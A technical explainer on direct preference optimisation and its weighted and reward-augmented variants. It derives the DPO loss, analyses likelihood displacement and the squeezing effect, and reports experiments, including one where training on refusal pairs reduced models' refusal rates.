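# Weighted and reward-augmented preference optimisation: fixing likelihood displacement and uneven token credit

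## From human comparisons to a training loss

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes responses of the better kind more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that does this with a fixed collection of comparisons and an ordinary training loop. Its loss depends only on how far the model has moved toward the better response minus how far it has moved toward the worse one.

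With this loss, the better response can become less likely even as the loss falls, a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one, and every word in a response gets equal credit or blame. Weighted and reward-augmented methods change the loss to address some of these problems. They weight pairs or single words, use numerical reward scores, or add terms that keep the better response likely.

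### Tokens and demonstrations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them, according to the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

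log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the usual name for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so we can split anything built from it into contributions from single tokens. Length alone also lowers the log-probability. For example, 200 tokens with probability one half each give a total of about −139, and 400 give about −277.

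Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before using any comparisons. People write good answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to lower −log π(y | x) on those answers. This can only push the model toward text that somebody has written, and writing is slow. Comparing two finished answers is often easier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000.

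### Rewards, and a penalty for drift

To train on comparisons one needs some account of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person sees each reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total. Because the formula depends only on the difference between rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The DPO derivation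 relies on this.

Real preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model only roughly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that raters with different tastes do not share a single reward. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, two independent raters would agree that often if every pair had a reward difference of about 1.6, so many labels in such data could easily have been reversed.

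Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, the preferred or "chosen" response y⁺, and the "rejected" response y⁻. The loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice.

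In the second stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the language model to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the model's own responses, so it measures how far the model has drifted from the reference. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises that drift. Without the penalty, the model could move towards text that the reward model scores wrongly, or end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

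### The DPO loss in four steps

RLHF uses several models and samples from one of them throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, in theory, training can skip both the reward model and the sampling.

The first step is to find the best policy for a given reward. Put both terms of the objective under one expectation and divide by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β over the model's own responses. Define the partition function

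Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

which adds up over every possible response. Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by Z(x) turns it into a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

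π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This also shows how strongly β affects the odds of one response over another. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.5, which the paper used for summarisation, the factor is about 7.

Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

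Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses.

The third step removes the β log Z(x) term. Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, and this term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels.

Finally, put the model in training, π, in place of π_opt, and choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

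L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, and the implicit reward is beta times a log-ratio. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

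The derivation assumes that π can represent any distribution, which no real network can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that minimising the DPO loss can then reverse the order of preferences or lower the expected reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare RLHF and DPO when the models are limited in this way. With unlimited data, the two methods reach equally good policies if the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough to represent the truth. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and if only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi also note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so the model can violate it during training.

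### What one update does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal coefficients. The σ factor scales both changes. It is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.88 when the implicit rewards are in the wrong order by 2, and falls to 0.12 when they are in the right order by 2. A pair therefore affects training less as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor can make the model degenerate.

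The β in front scales the whole step, but its effect inside σ matters more. At β = 0.1 the margin must reach 20 before the σ factor drops to 0.12, while at β = 0.5 a margin of 4 is enough. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the updates shrink.

DPO thus already weights each pair by how well the model currently fits it, not by how strongly the rater preferred the winner.

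### Where the responses come from

RLHF is on-policy, meaning that each update uses responses from the current model. Basic DPO is offline, meaning that the response pairs are collected before training, perhaps from quite different models. The original recipe samples both responses from the reference policy, but its inventors expected people to reuse public datasets, and people do. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes most of the popular datasets as synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of others. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

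The drawback of offline data is that the pairs may be a poor guide to what the model would write. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that offline methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every policy training might reach, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses. Online DPO is a middle option that keeps the DPO loss but regularly draws new pairs from the current model and has them labelled. Lambert judges that plain DPO has performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons so far, but is still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

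### Three things the loss leaves out

The first is the absolute likelihood of either response. If the log-ratios are +1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, the margin is 3. If they are −4 and −7, the margin and the loss are the same as before, but the chosen response has become about 55 times less likely than when training began. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a paper on preference training for speech synthesis, lists three ways the margin can grow: the chosen likelihood rises, the rejected one falls, or both fall and the rejected one falls further. Researchers call a fall in the chosen responses' probability during such training likelihood displacement.

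The second is the size of the preference. The loss is computed the same way whether a pair contains a correct answer and a dangerously wrong one or two answers that raters could hardly tell apart. In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the size from how often raters agree, since a bigger reward difference means more agreement, but this requires many verdicts on the same or similar pairs. With one label per pair, the size is often lost even when it was measured. Many datasets began as numerical ratings that give a reward gap (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's), but DPO uses only the gap's sign.

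A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on token weighting, criticises this sum for counting every token equally, whether or not it had anything to do with the rejection. One wrong digit can make a 300-token solution wrong, and DPO penalises the other 299 tokens as well. Lambert says that tokens do receive different gradients, which lets the optimiser find the ones that matter. Both descriptions are partly right. The gradient of log π differs from token to token, but it is multiplied by the same number for every token in the response, regardless of which token was at fault. Assigning credit to individual tokens is hard in any case, because a preference between two whole responses is compatible with many different token rewards.

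### One general loss

Most of the remedies fit a single formula. Write ρₜ for the log-ratio of token t, with a plus sign for tokens of the chosen response and a minus sign for tokens of the rejected one:

L = −a · log σ(β[Σ w⁺ₜρ⁺ₜ − Σ w⁻ₜρ⁻ₜ] − m) − λ · log π(y⁺ | x)

| Symbol | Name | Effect | Value in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | pair weight | scales the preference loss of one pair | 1 |
| w | token weight | scales one token's log-ratio | 1 for every token |
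| m | target margin | raises the margin the pair has to reach | 0 |
| λ | anchor strength | rewards a high likelihood of the chosen response | 0 |

If training treats a, w and m as constants, the gradient is

∇L = −aβ · σ(m − β[Σ w⁺ₜρ⁺ₜ − Σ w⁻ₜρ⁻ₜ]) · [Σ w⁺ₜ∇log π(y⁺ₜ) − Σ w⁻ₜ∇log π(y⁻ₜ)] − λ∇log π(y⁺ | x)

where each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The pair weight and the target margin can both express a strong preference, but they act differently. Doubling a doubles the push at every stage of training. Raising m delays the point at which the push fades: with β = 0.1 and m = 2, the σ factor comes down to one half only when the margin reaches 20. The last term, the anchor term, does not fade as the margin grows, so it keeps pulling on the chosen response after the pair is in the right order.

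Published methods set these symbols differently. *GAW-PO* keeps each rejected token's weight between 0 and 1, so the weight can reduce a token's penalty but never increase it. One baseline in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets m equal to the recorded strength of the preference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries plain DPO with an anchor term at five values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on one popular test. If a weight depends on the model itself, the gradient must not flow through it, or the optimiser could lower the loss just by shrinking the weight. The speech synthesis paper describes this precaution for a method called WPO (Weighted Preference Optimization).

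The formula also covers SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which has no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response. This corresponds to a uniform reference, w equal to one over the length, and a positive m. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) catalogues other methods that fall outside the formula. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces the log σ with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) compares odds instead of the log-ratios used in DPO, and several losses score the chosen and rejected responses separately, with no margin between them.

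### How researchers score the results

Many experiments on these losses use another language model to judge the outputs. The DPO paper used GPT-4, which chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Three standard tests have since become the norm.

In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. To control for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction,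 and then calculated the win rate with the length term set to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, uses 500 difficult prompts from real users. The judge compares each answer with a baseline's twice, swapping their order the second time. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could confidently separate 23% of model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard.

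Tests with checkable answers, such as maths problems or multiple-choice questions, compare the output with a known solution, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A judge can assess responses to open-ended requests that have no such solution, but it can also be wrong where one exists. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. On a small set of maths questions, though, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution. If a model similar to the judge labelled the preference training pairs, a higher win rate may partly reflect a closer fit to that kind of judge's habits, such as favouring longer answers.

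## Likelihood displacement: what it is, why it happens and when it does harm

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement and defined it precisely. It has occurred on a dataset if training lowered both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and on a single pair if that pair's chosen response became less likely.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52, and training moves them to −55 and −67. The log-ratios are then −5 and −15, so the margin is 10. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the chosen response has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely.

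The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses must have become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one (paraphrases of it, say) and catastrophic if they are much worse. A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so the model was extremely unlikely to write this chosen response word for word. The fall in its probability matters mainly as evidence of what happened to the many similar responses that together have a real chance of appearing.

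Displacement and ranking failure are separate problems. In the example, the chosen response ends up far more likely than the rejected one. Suppose instead that the chosen response's log-probability rises from −60 to −55 while the rejected one's falls from −50 to −52. The loss drops to 0.40 without displacement, but the model still ranks the pair wrongly because the rejected response remains more likely. Other researchers have shown that DPO can leave such rankings uncorrected. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response was usually more likely than the rejected one, even as the probabilities of both fell.

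### How one update can lower both responses

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step, the log-probabilities therefore change in proportion to

chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

rejected: ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²

The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ measures how far an update that lowers the likelihood of one response also lowers that of the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and finds that it becomes a problem when the inner product is large relative to the gradients' lengths. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the two equations for a wide family of losses, with a separate multiplier on each response's gradient. In DPO the two multipliers are always equal. The paper also reports that the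 inner product is typically positive in fine-tuning, as one would expect for two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 3, the rejected response's gradient has length 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so their inner product is 12. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and the rejected one's by 12 − 25 = −13. Both fall, but the margin grows by 10. If the cosine similarity were 0.5, the inner product would be 7.5 and the chosen response's log-probability would rise by 1.5.

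The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen response's log-probability can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. A response tends to have a longer gradient if it has more tokens, or if the model gives those tokens low probability. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both log-probabilities can rise, with the chosen one rising faster. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* treats the rise in the rejected response as a safety risk, since that response may be the dangerous one.

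These equations hold for any network, but they take the inner product as given. To predict which preference pairs will undergo likelihood displacement, we need to know what the gradients contain.

### One-token responses: how preferring No to Never can raise Yes

A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W_z. The inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

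Suppose each response is a single token. DPO then moves the hidden state h along W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩. The tokens with the largest inner products gain the most, and the chosen token may not be one of them.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate runs from denial to assent, and the tokens are Yes at (1, 0.5), No at (−1, 0.5) and Never at (−2, 0.5). Subtracting Never from No gives (1, 0), which points towards assent. Moving one unit in that direction changes the logits of Yes, No and Never by +1, −1 and −2. This makes No more likely relative to Never, as the loss is designed to do, but it also makes Yes more likely relative to both. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the log-probability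 of No initially falls at a rate of 0.15 per unit, while that of Yes rises at a rate of 1.85.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. They treat the hidden embeddings as free parameters, alongside the unembeddings, and take the limit of a very small learning rate. The log-probability of the chosen token then changes at the rate

c · [m − (1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) · ⟨W⁺, W⁻⟩ − Σ_z π(z) · ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩]

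Here c is positive, m is never negative, and the sum runs over all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones. The chosen token can therefore become less likely if its unembedding is similar to the rejected token's, or if other likely tokens have unembeddings that align with the difference between the two. In real models, that difference can be nearly perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the component of the difference along No's unembedding has length 0.16 and the perpendicular component has length 3.14.

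To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would make a certain statement. They briefly fine-tuned three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of words. They repeated this with ten prompts for each model and pair, and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one point, and Yes was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while Maybe, No and Never became more likely.

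Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, long responses or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues saw displacement even with one prompt and one-word answers, so the first three can't be necessary. They also saw it when they skipped the supervised stage, and when they replaced DPO with IPO, which uses a squared-error loss.

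Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, so it often starts from a peak that the token reached during training and can be larger than the drop from start to finish. The appendix shows that in the OLMo runs on No over Never, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the top gainers, and a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In the runs on Yes over No, Yes was still 0.18 above its starting value after 100 steps, which doesn't count as displacement under the start-to-finish definition. I think the experiment is good evidence that training can push probability towards the opposite answer, but weak evidence that a model would stay there.

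### Longer responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the rate at which the chosen response's likelihood changes also depends on two sets of inner products between hidden embeddings. The first set pairs every position in the chosen response with every position in the rejected one, and mostly lowers the likelihood. The second pairs positions within the chosen response, and mostly raises it. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions.

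On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets they examined, so they simplified by setting all of them to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES(x, y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition but with the opposite sign, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

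Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES score. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking (the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores) and trained each model separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher CHES scores caused more displacement in every model. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell sharply with the highest-scoring subsets and rose with the lowest-scoring ones.

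They ran the same test with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The paper on DPOP, a variant of DPO with an anchor term, had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings predicted it here. With both measures, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset. Two responses can share few words and still have similar representations inside the model, which edit distance does not measure.

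Length may account for part of CHES's success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B has a 268-token chosen response and a 564-token rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a 508-token recipe as the chosen response and a 16-token fragment as the rejected one. The test had no length-only baseline. In their later filtering experiment, Razin and colleagues used a normalised score, which divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

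Training on one pair can also lower the probability of a response that another pair in the dataset prefers. This is obvious when the first pair rejects that response. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token answers, it can also happen when both of the first pair's answers are quite different from that response, because training on the first pair also moves probability towards its chosen answer on other prompts.

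### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask where the lost probability goes. In their DPO experiments, every response they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen response that the model had never trained on.

Their answer depends on how the softmax logits change when training lowers a token's probability. Suppose a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of token y⁻, and only the logits can change. The step lowers the logit of y⁻ by η(1 − π(y⁻)) and raises the logit of every other token z by η · π(z), so the logit of the most likely of the other tokens increases most.

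If four tokens have probabilities 0.700, 0.200, 0.099 and 0.001, and we push down the last one, the rejected token, with η = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.799, 0.139, 0.062 and 0.0002. The rejected token lost less than 0.001, so nearly all of the top token's gain of 0.1 came from the two tokens in the middle. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected token is already unlikely.

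A chosen response written by people or by another model is likely to contain many of those middle tokens. Ren and Sutherland tested whether the top tokens were gaining probability by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, ordinary supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. They suggest this concentration of probability on the top tokens could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

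Other groups have since seen the same pattern. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the small model Pythia-410M on dialogue preferences. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the most likely responses rose by 5.9. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports squeezing when DPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

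The theory could also explain why fresh responses from the current model work better than old ones from elsewhere. A model's own samples are rarely very improbable under that model, so pushing their probability down causes less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tried to get a similar benefit offline by running supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out more likely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of the standard recipe in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3.

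### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all three accounts, likelihood displacement comes from the push against the rejected response. The gradient entanglement account gives the exact condition under which the chosen response's likelihood falls, but it does not identify which responses gain likelihood. The embedding analysis estimates which preference pairs meet that condition. Ren and Sutherland write that their conclusions align well with those of Razin and colleagues, who nevertheless see an important gap in the squeezing account.

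Their objection is that DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which can cancel the squeezing effect. If the hidden embedding h stays fixed and each response is one token, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate of c · (1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) · ‖h‖², which is never negative. So in the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the squeezing effect exists but displacement can't happen. With one-token responses, displacement requires h to change. The proof covers only a single pair of one-token responses. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different prefixes, so the upward push need not cancel the squeezing effect.

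The accounts also differ on where the probability goes. Under squeezing, it moves to whatever was already most likely, while under the embedding analysis it moves to tokens that align with W⁺ − W⁻, which may have been unlikely before. Both effects can occur in the same run. For long responses, neither theory can yet predict whether the outputs that gain probability will be good or bad, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

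### When training on refusals makes a model refuse less

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of the time. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on these preferences for one epoch with DPO.

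Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this. In one case, Llama gave two almost identical refusals before training when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after training.

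For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. For these prompts, the loss lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of another that differs mainly in wording, much as in the experiment with No and Never. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The models had written these responses themselves, so the rejected ones were probably not unlikely enough to cause severe squeezing, which makes the similarity between the paired responses a better explanation here.

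Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. The second replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various other models and labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training run | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
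|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not drop |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose by more than with the supervised term |

The last row is surprising because filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. The low-scoring pairs mostly paired a refusal with a non-refusal, so training probably made compliance less likely in general, and the probability lost by the chosen refusals could go to other refusals.

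The runs differed in more than which pairs they used. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is only about 18 pairs, and one epoch on those is much less training than one epoch on the full set. A run on a random 5% would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of less training. The gold runs also used one-fifth the learning rate of the others. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

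### Is a falling chosen likelihood a defect?

Calling displacement a defect assumes that the chosen response ought to become more likely. The theory behind DPO does not require this. Under the optimal policy from the previous section, the log-ratio of any response is

log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

A response should therefore gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is never less than the average reward of the reference policy's responses. The preferred response in a pair doesn't necessarily meet this threshold. If a weak model wrote both responses, the better one may be worse than what the current model usually produces, in which case ideal training would make both less likely.

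Some decline may also be a consequence of earlier supervised training. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from *From r to Q∗* (2024), by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, which links the average log-ratio to a KL divergence. Suppose supervised training on the chosen responses worked perfectly, so that the reference policy now produces responses with exactly the same distribution. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then

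E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π) ≤ 0

Supervised training has already made these responses as likely, on average, as any policy could, so any later change can only lower that average. Ren and Sutherland found that longer supervised training before DPO made the likelihood fall further, which fits this argument.

The argument does not show that every fall is inevitable or harmless. Real supervised training stops well short of a perfect fit, and Razin and colleagues saw falls without it. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference policy, only the average log-ratio over chosen and rejected responses together has to fall. For example, if the reference gives two answers a 50% chance each and training moves the chosen one to 80% and the rejected one to 20%, their log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. The average is negative even though the chosen answer has become more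 likely. Where the argument does apply, the fall is as large as the drift from the reference, so a fall of 50 log units would still be a reason to worry.

A higher likelihood for the chosen responses does not reliably mean better answers. The refusal experiment is one counterexample. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found more generally that making the better responses more likely does not necessarily improve performance. The supervised training on both responses that Ren and Sutherland proposed is further evidence. It improved their win rates, but when Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 log units, slightly more than with plain DPO.

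According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), one reason DPO can improve a model's output despite displacement is that the loss of probability is concentrated on outlier tokens. A few unusual tokens can account for much of the fall in a long response's log-probability, while the rest stays about as likely as before.

The push against rejected responses may even be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that makes chosen responses more likely from the part that makes rejected ones less likely. Late in training, the second part shaped the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. This suggests that it may help DPO handle new kinds of input better than supervised training does. If so, removing it to protect the chosen response would weaken that advantage.

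### What separates harmless from harmful displacement

Whether displacement does harm depends mainly on what the model now produces instead. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost from one can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. In mathematics, few final answers are correct, so they expect almost any displacement to do harm. They cite several papers in which DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning tests. Even in mathematics, a fall in the probability of one written solution is harmless if that probability moves to other correct solutions.

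It also matters whether the two responses differ in the quality that training is meant to improve, as a refusal and a compliant answer do but two refusals do not. Near-identical pairs are therefore worth checking first, although discarding them has drawbacks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and changes how the model trains on them. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPOP and better than DPO with an added supervised term.

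The chosen response's log-probability fell both when refusals collapsed and when they increased, so it can't be used to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. A more direct test is to sample new responses during training and score them for the intended behaviour. Tracking the most likely responses can also reveal squeezing. If their probabilities rise while those of the chosen response and its paraphrases all fall, the model is concentrating on what it already tended to write.

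## Loss terms that keep the chosen response likely

Several remedies for displacement break the symmetry of the DPO update by pushing harder on the chosen response or less hard on the rejected one. Write d⁺ and d⁻ for the two multipliers, and take again the pair whose gradients have lengths 3 and 5 and an inner product of 12. A small step then changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: 9d⁺ − 12d⁻

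rejected: 12d⁺ − 25d⁻

When d⁺ = d⁻, the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fall. The chosen response's likelihood stops falling once d⁺ is 1.33 times d⁻, and the rejected response's likelihood starts to rise once d⁺ is more than 2.08 times d⁻.

### Anchors

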